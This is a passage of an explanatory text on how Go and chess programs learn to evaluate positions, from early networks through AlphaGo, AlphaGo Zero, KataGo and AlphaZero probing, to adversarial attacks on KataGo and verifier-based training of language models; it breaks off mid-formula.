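Schraudolph and colleagues changed both things. The new network applied the same small sets of weights all over the board, with some adjustment for the edges, and treated a position with the colours reversed as the same position seen from the other side. It had fewer than 500 weights, while the first network had more than 3,000. It also had an output for every point, which learned from a reward of +1 or −1 when a player captured a stone there, and again at the end if the point was one side's territory. Under the rules they used, the score consists of captures and territory, so these rewards didn't change the objective.

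If Black loses a corner but wins the rest of the board, a network trained only on the game's result learns only that Black won. With a reward for each point on the board, the network can also learn that Black's stones failed in the corner and succeeded elsewhere, because each point has its own output. Two decades later, KataGo's predictions of who will own each point serve the same purpose.

The new network trained only against itself and narrowly surpassed Wally after 3,000 games. The first network had needed about 220 times as many. Because the researchers changed the structure and the rewards together, the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

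A stronger opponent helped too. A network trained against Wally, which made some random moves to keep the games even, soon did better than the one that played only itself. After about 2,000 games, both networks began to adapt too closely to their opponents and got worse against Many Faces of Go. The researchers then trained a network against Many Faces itself, and after 1,000 more games it could reliably beat that program at a low skill setting (2 to 3 out of 20). This setting largely turned off the program's lookahead, so the match mainly compared how well the two evaluated positions. But the network had trained against the same opponent, and it still evaluated positions better in the opening than later in the game.

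Markus Enzensberger's NeuroGo (1996) used temporal-difference learning but built more knowledge of Go into the network, including information about connected stones. Bouzy and Cazenave concluded in 2001 that temporal-difference learning was the quickest way to get an average Go program, but that no learning method had yet produced very impressive results. In 2006, Crazy Stone won an online tournament ahead of eight other programs, including NeuroGo. The tournament had only six rounds, and Coulom thought luck had played a large part.

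## From AlphaGo to KataGo: learning to judge a whole board

The Go networks of the 1990s had at most a few thousand weights. By 2015 researchers could train networks with millions, and they first used them to predict moves instead of results. A recorded game has only one result, but it includes a strong player's move in every position, so it provides far more examples for predicting moves. One 12-layer network predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions and beat GNU Go in 97% of games without any search, but it did not estimate who was winning. AlphaGo added a second network to do that, after two stages of training had produced a player strong enough for the network to learn from.

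### Imitating strong players

Silver and colleagues began with 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played by strong amateurs on the KGS internet server. They trained a policy network by raising the probability it gave, for each position, to the move the human had played. It was a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns all over the board and combines them, layer by layer, into larger ones.

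The most accurate version of the network picked the human's move in 57.0% of the positions held back for testing. It averaged its answers over the board's eight rotations and reflections, which took 55 milliseconds per position. When Silver and colleagues used it in AlphaGo's search, the program won only 5% of games against the version with the standard network. The standard network was less accurate, at 55.4%, but took only 5 milliseconds, so the program could search many more positions.

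Even that was too slow for playouts, where a program has to choose hundreds of moves to finish one game. For playouts, they trained a much simpler policy that used only small patterns of stones. It matched the human's move 24.2% of the time but needed only 2 microseconds per move.

### From imitation to winning

A network that imitates people also learns their mistakes, so in the second stage a copy of the policy network learned from the results of about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, all played within a day. Silver and colleagues picked the opponent at random from these earlier versions so that the network wouldn't adapt too closely to the latest one.

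At first, every move in a won game got the same credit. Once Silver and colleagues had a value network, they repeated the training and weighted each move by z − v(s), the result minus the result expected beforehand. If the player already stood at +0.8, a win counts for only 0.2 and a loss for −1.8, so the program gets little credit for winning a game that was nearly won. The change made the program slightly stronger.

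The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated humans. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

### Thirty million results

The value network has almost the same structure as the policy network, but it outputs a single number, v, between −1 and 1. Silver and colleagues fitted it by least squares, adjusting the weights to reduce the average of (z − v)².

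Suppose the player to move wins 60 out of 100 games from a position and loses 40. The average squared error is

0.6(1 − v)² + 0.4(−1 − v)²,

which is smallest at the expected outcome, v = 0.2. The network can therefore learn values from results alone, and nobody has to tell it that a position is worth 0.2.

Silver and colleagues first tried this on all 29.4 million positions in the KGS games. There were only 160,000 games, so about 184 positions shared each result, and neighbouring positions differed by a single stone. A network can do well on such data by recognizing which game a position comes from. For example, an unusual shape in one corner may stay on the board from move 40 to move 200, and the network can learn that this shape goes with a win for White, even if White won because of a fight on the other side of the board.

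To prevent this, they generated a new set of more than 30 million games and took one position from each. In each game, the imitation network played up to a randomly chosen point. The program then played one completely random legal move and recorded the position, and the self-play network finished the game. The imitation network's moves and the random move varied the positions. Since the self-play network chose every move after the recorded position, the game's result was an unbiased sample of that position's value under the self-play network's play.

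| Training games | Positions from each game | Error on training positions | Error on test positions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human games | about 184 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Self-play games | 1 | 0.226 | 0.234 |

The error on the training positions rose because the network could no longer memorize games, but the gap between training and test error almost disappeared. The narrowing of this gap is better evidence of generalization than the fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234. The two test sets contained different kinds of games, and a game that includes a random move may be easier to predict than one between two careful people.

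Later programs trained on many positions from each game instead of just one, and limited memorization in other ways, such as continually replacing old games with new ones.

### The value of a position for one particular player

The network predicts what happens when AlphaGo's self-play policy, p, plays both sides. Silver and colleagues would have liked the value under perfect play, v\*, and used this as a substitute:

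v_network(s) ≈ v_p(s) ≈ v\*(s).

The test error measures only the first approximation. If Black has a forced win that the self-play policy finds 70% of the time, and loses otherwise, more games bring the network's estimate closer to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, although v\* is 1. Getting it closer to 1 requires games between better players, or a search that finds the win.

AlphaGo played better with a value network trained on games played by the self-play policy than with one trained on games played by the weaker imitation policy. For the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, DeepMind trained the value network on fast games that the full AlphaGo program, including its search, played against itself. DeepMind repeated this several times, so that each new value network predicted the results of a stronger player's games.

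But the search worked better when the imitation network suggested moves than when the stronger self-play network did. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people choose from a wider range of promising moves, whereas self-play concentrates on the one that seems best.

### Comparing the network with playouts

Silver and colleagues compared the value network with playouts on positions from human expert games, predicting each game's result from either one value network calculation or the average of 100 playouts. The value network was consistently more accurate than playouts with the fast policy. It came close to the accuracy of playouts in which the self-play network chose every move, with 15,000 times less computation, since 100 playouts of about 150 moves each would take 15,000 network calculations instead of one.

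In a match, AlphaGo used both methods. When its Monte Carlo tree search reached a new position, it estimated the value as

V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of a single fast playout. Setting λ to 0 leaves out the playout and setting it to 1 leaves out the value network. The table gives ratings for each choice, with and without the policy network suggesting moves. A lead of 230 points corresponds to winning 79% of games.

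| How AlphaGo judged positions | With the policy network | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value network only (λ = 0) | 2,177 | 1,655 |
| Playouts only (λ = 1) | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Equal mixture (λ = 0.5) | 2,890 | 2,077 |

With the policy network in use, the version of AlphaGo that evaluated positions by playouts alone won 61% of its games against the version that used the value network alone, even though the value network had done better on the accuracy test. A search combines thousands of playouts from related positions, so much of their random error cancels out, while a value network that misjudges one position will probably misjudge similar ones too. Without the policy network, the value network alone was stronger than playouts alone, so neither method is better in every program.

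The mixture of value network and playouts won at least 95% of its games against either method alone. The two methods make different kinds of mistakes. The value network approximates the result of strong play, while a playout gives the exact score of a game made up of weak moves. Averaging two estimates with unrelated errors of the same typical size reduces the typical error by about 30%.

The value network accounted for only part of AlphaGo's strength. Removing it lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, while removing the policy network lowered it by 813. But even when AlphaGo evaluated positions with the value network alone, it was stronger than Crazy Stone, the best other program in the tournament, which was rated 1,929.

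### Search as a teacher

AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games and without playouts. It replaced the two networks with one that has two outputs: p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the result for the player to move. It began with random weights and played games against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. In every simulation, the search followed the stored tree by choosing the move a with the highest

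Q(s, a) + kP(s, a)√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average value the search has found so far after that move, and P is the probability the network gave it. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves in the position, and the constant k controls how widely the search explores. At first, the search mostly follows the network's suggestions, but Q matters more as the counts grow.

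Suppose the network gives three moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The search starts with A but soon finds a reply that leaves the player in a bad position. It then spends most of its time on B, and the final visit counts are 240, 1,280 and 80. Dividing these by their total, 1,600, gives a new distribution, π, of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05. It is better than the original because it takes into account replies that the network's single evaluation of the position did not.

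AlphaGo Zero usually played the better-supported move, and it also trained its network to match π, so that next time the network would suggest B without the search. The next search could then start from better suggestions and look further ahead. Even if the program loses, a game of 200 moves gives 200 of these training targets, one for each position, whereas AlphaGo in its self-play stage had only the result of each game to learn from.

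### The loss function term by term

Silver and colleagues trained both outputs together by minimizing

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

- (z − v)² compares the predicted result with the real one. If the network predicted v = 0.4 and the player won, this term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If the player lost, it is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96.
- −πᵀ log p compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. It multiplies the logarithm of each move's probability by the search's probability for that move, adds up the products and changes the sign. In the example with three moves, it is −(0.15 ln 0.60 + 0.80 ln 0.30 + 0.05 ln 0.10) ≈ 1.15. If the network had matched the search exactly, it would have been about 0.61, the lowest possible value for this π.
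- c‖θ‖² adds up the squares of all the network's weights, θ, and multiplies the total by c = 0.0001. This discourages very large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorizing its data.

Only z in this formula comes from outside the program. The search calculates π from the network's own estimates, together with the rules. If those estimates were the same for every position, Q would be the same for every move, and the search would divide its simulations roughly in proportion to P. Then π would be almost identical to p, and the network would have nothing to learn from it. The results of finished games make the estimates differ. (Near the end of a game, the search can also reach finished boards, which the rules score in the same way.)

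Learning therefore starts with nearly finished positions, where even random games show which side tends to win. Once the network can judge these positions, the search can use the network's estimates to choose better moves earlier in the game, and the network learns to judge earlier positions from the results of the improved games.

Search doesn't always improve on the network's suggestions. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang describes a program that resigns so often that its recent training games contain few endings. The value output gets worse at judging late positions, and the search carries those errors back to the current move. The search may then prefer a worse move than the policy output suggested, and training would teach the network to copy it. Jang recommends playing some games to the end to prevent this. AlphaGo Zero played 10% of its games to the end, although Silver and colleagues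 said they did this to check how often it resigned games it could have won.

### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games over three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, and at the end of the run it won a match against that version by 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs) in the match, compared with its opponent's 48.

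In a longer run, AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games against itself, using a network twice as deep. It then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, an improved version of AlphaGo that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Master used the same kind of network and learning method but was first trained on human games.

AlphaGo Zero also had a better network than AlphaGo, so the 100–0 score doesn't show how much human games had held AlphaGo back. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the network's design separately by training several networks on the same games. A newer type of network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, improved the rating by over 600 points. Combining policy and value in one network added about 600 more.

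They also trained a network of the new design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves and the results of their games better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. A network can be better at predicting how human games end and still be a worse guide to winning, because it has learned what happens when humans play out the rest of the game.

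### Removing more of Go

AlphaZero, later in 2017, removed features of AlphaGo Zero that depended on Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected its training positions, since the rules of Go are the same in every direction. AlphaZero didn't, because chess pawns only move forward. It also predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws. AlphaZero always used its latest network for self-play, whereas AlphaGo Zero had switched to a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far.

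MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, looked ahead without using the rules of the game. AlphaZero used the rules to work out the position that followed each move it considered. MuZero instead learned to turn the current board into a list of numbers and predict how each move would change that list, and it searched through these predictions. It still needed the real rules to determine its legal moves and the result of each game it learned from. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go.

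### KataGo: 361 smaller lessons

All these programs needed a great deal of computing. Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years, or 41 chips running for a year. He attributes part of this to the value output, which learns from only one noisy result, a win or a loss, per game. His own program, KataGo, gets more information from the same final board.

Besides the result, KataGo's network predicts who will own each of the 361 points and what the final score will be. Its ownership loss is

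−(1.5/361) × the sum, over all points, of log(probability given to the actual owner).

Wu also gave the win-or-loss prediction a weight of 1.5, so in training the average error across the board counts as much as the error in predicting the result.

Suppose KataGo gives Black a 90% chance of owning a twelve-point corner, but Black's group dies and White gets all twelve points. It predicts the other 349 points correctly with 99% confidence. Training corrects each prediction in proportion to its error, which is 0.9 for each point in the corner and 0.01 for every other point, so the correction is 90 times as strong in the corner. The game's result alone wouldn't show which part of the board the network had misjudged. The win prediction also improves, because it uses many of the same weights.

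The network predicts a probability for every possible final margin, and this prediction is trained with two losses. The first depends only on the probability given to the exact margin. The second is smaller when the prediction is close. For every possible score, it compares the predicted probability that the margin is below that score with whether it actually was. If Black wins by 7 and the network put all its probability on 6, the prediction is wrong at one score and the loss is 0.02, whereas if it put all its probability on 20, the prediction is wrong at 13 scores and the loss is 0.26.

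These extra targets narrow down where KataGo's judgement was wrong, which is part of credit assignment. They don't identify the move that killed the group, and the search still has to find better moves. They require no human judgement, because the program already has to work out who owns each point to know who won. Wu suggests the same approach for any result that is a sum or combination of smaller events. This works only if the smaller events can be observed, as they can on a finished Go board.

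### How much computing this saved

KataGo's main run took 19 days on about 27 graphics processors (GPUs), or 1.4 GPU-years, and produced 4.2 million games. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, had needed about 74 GPU-years on the same type of processor. KataGo surpassed it, and won 239 of 400 games against it when both used the same number of simulations per move.

Predicting ownership and score accounts for only part of this fifty-fold saving. Wu trained versions of KataGo, each with one improvement removed, for about two days. The table shows how much more training each version needed to reach the same strength.

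| Improvement removed | What it does | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---:|
| Ownership and score | Predicts the details behind the result | 65% |
| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 60% |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Supplies information such as liberties and speeds up the end of the game | 55% |
| Varying the amount of search | Saves time on most moves to play more games | 37% |
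| Predicting the opponent's reply | Adds another prediction at each move | 30% |
| Forced exploration | Tries unlikely moves without teaching the network to copy the bad ones | 25% |

Ownership and score made the largest difference, and they still helped at the end of these runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional. Multiplying all six factors gives about a nine-fold saving. Wu thought this was too low because several improvements were still growing in importance when the short runs ended, but he also attributed some of the remaining difference to how the programs were built.

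KataGo also varies the amount of search because each game gives only one result. The value output learns more from many games, but good move targets need long searches. At first, KataGo ran 600 simulations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the rest, and trained only on positions with the longer search. This averages 225 simulations per move instead of 600, so the program can play about 2.7 times as many games with the same amount of computation, though it gets about a third fewer move targets.

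*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of later KataGo networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, roughly 30 times the 513 used in Wu's first run.

### Rebuilding AlphaGo for a few thousand dollars

By 2026, one person could reproduce much of this work. Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing, with language models helping to write the code. His open-source program is based on AlphaGo and adds ideas from AlphaGo Zero and KataGo, according to the page About AutoGo. In *AutoGo*, the description published with the code, Jang reports that his best model wins 77% of games against a recent KataGo network. This figure is his own and depends heavily on how much search each program may do.

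The low price also depends on earlier work. Jang advises starting with games by human experts or an existing Go program, so that the value output is reasonable before the search relies on it. For starting from scratch, he suggests random games on a small board. He found that training on 50,000 of these games produces a fairly good value function for 9×9, and that much of what a network learns there carries over to the full board.

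He also tried transformers, the type of network behind language models, in place of convolutional networks, but couldn't make them perform better on his budget. A convolutional network starts out suited to local patterns, while a transformer has to learn that nearby stones matter to each other.

### In what sense this is intuition

Strong Go players can often tell within seconds who is ahead, and Jang compares the value network to this ability. The network only has to predict who is likely to win, not the exact board a hundred moves later. One different stone could change that board, but many different continuations may lead to the same winner.

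"Intuition" is a fair word for this if it means a quick judgement, learned from experience, that comes without reasons. When AlphaGo Zero's network played the move it gave the highest probability, with no search, it had a rating of 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 using its full search. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so calculation still improved greatly on the network's quick judgements.

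AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions from far more games than a person could play. Its shorter run used 4.9 million games, which would take someone playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years.

AlphaGo Zero also learned some things in a different order from people. One of the first tactics that people learn is the ladder, a chase in which each threat to capture forces the next move, sometimes right across the board. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in its training. A likely reason is that a single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether the chase works. A person can follow the moves one by one, but a network has to produce its output in a fixed number of steps. For both AlphaGo and KataGo, the programmers used a small search to work out the ladders and included the results in the network's input.

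## What learned evaluation captures and where it fails

AlphaZero's network can rate a chess position at +0.4, but its output includes no explanation. Anyone who wants one has to examine the more than 16,000 numbers that each layer of the network computes. Researchers have found a good deal of ordinary chess knowledge in these numbers, and some ideas that grandmasters could learn from. In Go, other researchers have found positions that the strongest networks judge less accurately than an amateur would.

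### Looking for chess concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes, which are small, separate models that estimate a concept from a network's internal numbers, or activations. A concept here is any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The researchers took many concepts from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8, including material, mobility, king safety and threats, and wrote 116 more themselves.

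For a concept such as mobility, they ran 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded the activations z of one layer. They then fitted a weighted sum,

g(z) = w · z + b,

to the mobility scores, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights in w to zero. On 30,000 new positions, they measured how well the probe did by

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

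A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The researchers repeated this for every layer and at many stages of a million-step training run to see when each concept appeared and how deep in the network.

The probe for Stockfish's total score predicted it poorly for the first 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps its r² was above 0.75 from the tenth of the network's 20 layers onward, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network computes at least one move ahead before the search begins. Many concepts about pawns were hard to recover. The penalty on the weights may be part of the reason, since there are more pawns than any other kind of piece.

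McGrath and colleagues also looked at the 12 most extreme cases in which the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's. In all of them, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish handles such captures in its quiescence search. AlphaZero has no such search, so its network has to account for them.

### Material first, king safety later

They also tried to predict the network's value output v from the concepts, using v ≈ tanh(w · c + b), where c lists the concept scores for a position and w their weights. With piece counts alone, the weights approached the conventional piece values by about 128,000 training steps. With more concepts, material began to predict the value at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000.

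Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, described the same order without having seen these measurements. He read samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training. He found that the 16,000-step version estimated the value of the pieces only crudely and lost material in complicated exchanges, while the 32,000-step version estimated it well. The main improvement he saw between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in evaluating attacks on the king.

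Like human beginners, the network learned about material first, but the rules of chess did not determine everything it learned. In four training runs, two networks came to prefer the Berlin Defence as a reply to the Ruy Lopez opening, and the other two preferred the older reply of moving the a-pawn. The two replies are about equally good, so chance could decide which one a network preferred.

### What a probe does and doesn't show

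Anyone can work out mobility by counting the legal moves on the board, so the network can't add information about it. A successful probe shows that the network has put that information into a form that a simple weighted sum can use. To check this, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes with the raw board as input, and probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept.

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Suppose the network tracks how many squares each side controls and never computes mobility. The two are usually correlated, so a probe for mobility would succeed anyway. Testing the probe on new positions wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the correlation holds there too. The value regression has the same limit. It shows that material predicts the network's output, but not that the network calculates its output from material.

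A better test would be to change the activations that seem to represent the concept and see whether the output changes as expected. McGrath and colleagues point out that this may put the network into a state that never occurs in play, where its output means little.

A probe's failure is just as hard to interpret. In a well-trained network, probes for threats do best in an early layer and much worse in later ones. The later layers may have used the information and then dropped it, or they may store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

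### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that chess players might not have. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations, and used optimization to find a direction along which positions in the line AlphaZero selected scored higher than positions in a worse line from the same search.

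Many directions found this way are useless, so they applied two filters. The first kept a concept only if it was teachable, meaning that a weaker network trained on examples of it then chose AlphaZero's move more often in other examples. The second kept a concept only if it was new, which they judged by whether activations from AlphaZero's games could express it better than activations from human games.

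Four top grandmasters then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each. They first looked for the best move themselves, then studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version of the study in 2025 as *Bridging the human-AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

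This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because people could use the concepts. But with so few puzzles, a handful of answers can noticeably change a player's score. All four players saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group that only practised. The study counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, which means the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero. That probably improved their chess, since AlphaZero is the stronger player, but the study didn't test this in games.

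### A weak player that beats KataGo

These studies examined what the networks get right, on positions from ordinary games or from AlphaZero's own. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for mistakes in the Go program KataGo by training an adversary, a second program whose only purpose was to beat it. The adversary learned from games against fixed versions of KataGo, starting with early, weak ones and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. During its search, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

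The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting the scoring rules. It left dead stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without capturing them, which gave up the points around them under Tromp–Taylor rules. Wang and colleagues stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass until all its remaining moves were inside provably safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

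A new adversary trained against the protected KataGo found a flaw in how KataGo evaluated positions. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo could have saved the stones but usually failed to detect the danger. Its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed just one move before the capture.

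The table shows how often this adversary beat KataGo with the passing rule switched off again.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it had not simply become a better Go player.

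The attack also worked on programs the adversary had never played. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though amateurs can beat it. People using the attack did much better. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones. Others have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai in the same way.

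### Why self-play left the gap

Self-play did not prevent this, even though each new version of KataGo trained against an opponent playing to beat it. Some idealized forms of self-play do converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo trained almost entirely against opponents that evaluated positions the way it did.

Suppose KataGo's network rates a ring-shaped group as safe when it can in fact be captured. In self-play, the attacking copy won't spend ten moves surrounding the group, so the defending copy won't lose it. The game ends as the network predicted, and training doesn't correct the error. The network's estimate can then be accurate for games between two copies of KataGo but completely wrong under perfect play.

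The average error also hides the problem. If one position in a million contains such a ring, and the network outputs +1 where the outcome is −1, the squared error there is (−1 − 1)² = 4. That adds 0.000004 to the average, which is too little to notice next to AlphaGo's test error of 0.234.

Deeper search helps only if it reaches the capture, because the same network evaluates the positions where the search stops. If the search considers three moves at every turn, going from 4,096 positions to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, adds only about seven moves of depth, since 3⁷ is 2,187. Real searches are less even and follow some lines much further, but the network also guides which moves they examine, and it is unlikely to favor moves that rescue a group it evaluates as safe.

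### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training against the improved KataGo, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer. David Wu had suggested that convolutional networks might judge whether a group is alive by a local method that fails on large groups. The transformer program trained only on its own games and won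 two of three games against professionals.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Wins for a newly trained adversary |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks used rings of stones. People would see only slight differences between them, and none is much harder to defend against than another. The networks learned to handle the versions they had seen without learning the general rule. The May 2024 network had trained on more than twice as many of these positions as the one that lost 47% of its games in 2023.

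Another adversary exploited a mistake unrelated to rings. KataGo gave away two stones as if it could then take one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. This adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and a smaller share when KataGo searched longer.

The defences did make attacks require more computing. One adversary trained from an early version won 81% of its games against the arms-race program when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Search helps more once training has partly repaired the network's judgement. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known attack takes little computing, while finding the next one took 18 times as much in their arms race. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe.

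The transformer's failure makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause. They think self-play is the most likely remaining explanation, but they can't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't settle how well 2026 networks would hold up.

### A 99% chance for whom?

A value estimate can mislead even when the network has no blind spot, because the estimate is based on a particular way of continuing the game. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone handicap. This start gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning and an 18.5-point lead, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had five hours per game. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns, as the Guangzhou newspaper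 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

Shin lost the first game. He told Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's unusual second move might have lost it a point, but also made his month of preparation useless. In the middle of the game he tried to split two white groups, and the estimate favored KataGo for the first time. He resigned after 245 moves, almost 29 points behind.

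In the second game he played a long memorized opening sequence, which settled a quarter of the board in about 50 moves and left KataGo less room for complications. He won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%.

The starting estimate is for a game in which both players are as strong as KataGo. They make mistakes at about the same rate, so the lead usually survives. Against a stronger opponent, the lead shrinks as the game goes on. If Shin loses an average of 0.15 points more per move than KataGo, a lead of 18.5 points disappears after about 120 of his moves, roughly as many as one player makes in a full game. The estimate of 18.5 points can therefore be accurate even if Shin's chance of winning is far below 99%.

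Three games aren't enough to show how far. If Shin's chance of winning each game was p, the probability of two wins and one loss was 3p²(1 − p).

| Shin's chance in each game | Probability of two wins and one loss |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 18.9% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 67% | 44.4% |
| 99% | 2.9% |

Two wins out of three are about as likely for a player with a 10% chance of winning each game as for one with a 99% chance. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%, so the match alone hardly rules out even the starting estimate. Shin's practice games are better evidence. International Business Times reported in *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* that he had never beaten a program of similar strength with two stones. A player with a 99% chance would lose two games in a row only once in 10,000 attempts.

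Shin changed his opening after the first game, so the three games weren't repetitions of one experiment. He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap. The match isn't evidence about the ring attack, because he won by protecting territory and winning an ordinary fight in the centre.

Shin thought KataGo's weakness was that it is "too perfect" and doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. We would expect this of a program that evaluates moves against strong replies. Suppose White can either play a quiet move that loses by 8 points or set a trap that loses by 12 if Black answers correctly. If a human would miss the answer 30% of the time, the trap is the better choice. A search that evaluates both moves against Black's correct answer will choose the quiet move.

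### Rare flaws or systematic error?

One reading of the evidence is that learned evaluation is sound apart from a few odd gaps. KataGo came out in 2019, and professionals and enthusiasts used it for years without anyone reporting the ring problem. Its judgements hold up in ordinary games, and the concepts inside AlphaZero's chess network largely match what strong players know. An adversary can also play any number of games against a frozen opponent and consult that opponent's network. Nobody has done this to a human champion, so we don't know how many such gaps a person has.

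The other reading is that good average results hide systematic errors. Random errors would differ from one program to the next and shrink as the search averaged more positions. But the ring error appears in programs trained separately by different teams, and it persists when the network design changes and when the search covers ten million positions. The programs misjudge whether a group is alive, which is the central question in evaluating a Go position, and beginners can quickly learn to avoid this mistake.

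The evidence supports the second reading on the kind of error and the first on how often it matters. How often a flaw appears depends on who chooses the positions. The rings hardly ever arise in games between people or between copies of KataGo, but they decided 97% of the games against an opponent that aimed for them. A player reviewing a past game can therefore rely on KataGo's estimate in nearly every position. The estimate is not reliable against an opponent looking for its mistakes, and measuring its accuracy on ordinary games would not have revealed this.

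## Tasks whose answers can be checked but whose steps cannot

A maths problem with a known answer resembles a game of Go, because a short program can check the final answer against the correct one, but there is no quick way to tell how promising a half-finished solution is. The same is true of a programming exercise with a set of tests. In both, a program called a verifier checks the finished answer, much as the rules of Go determine the winner of a finished game. Companies now train language models with verifiers and, as with AlphaGo, they have to work out which steps led to the result.

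### One reward for a whole answer

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first having it imitate worked solutions. The model wrote out its reasoning and put its final answer in a box. It earned a reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a verifier ran the model's code on a set of tests. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

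During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model learned from about 5.3 million answers, roughly the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. But AlphaGo Zero also had a training target for every move, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero had one result for an answer of up to 65,536 tokens.

The training method compares answers to the same question. The model writes a group of 16 answers, and each gets an advantage,

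A_i = (r_i − m) / σ,

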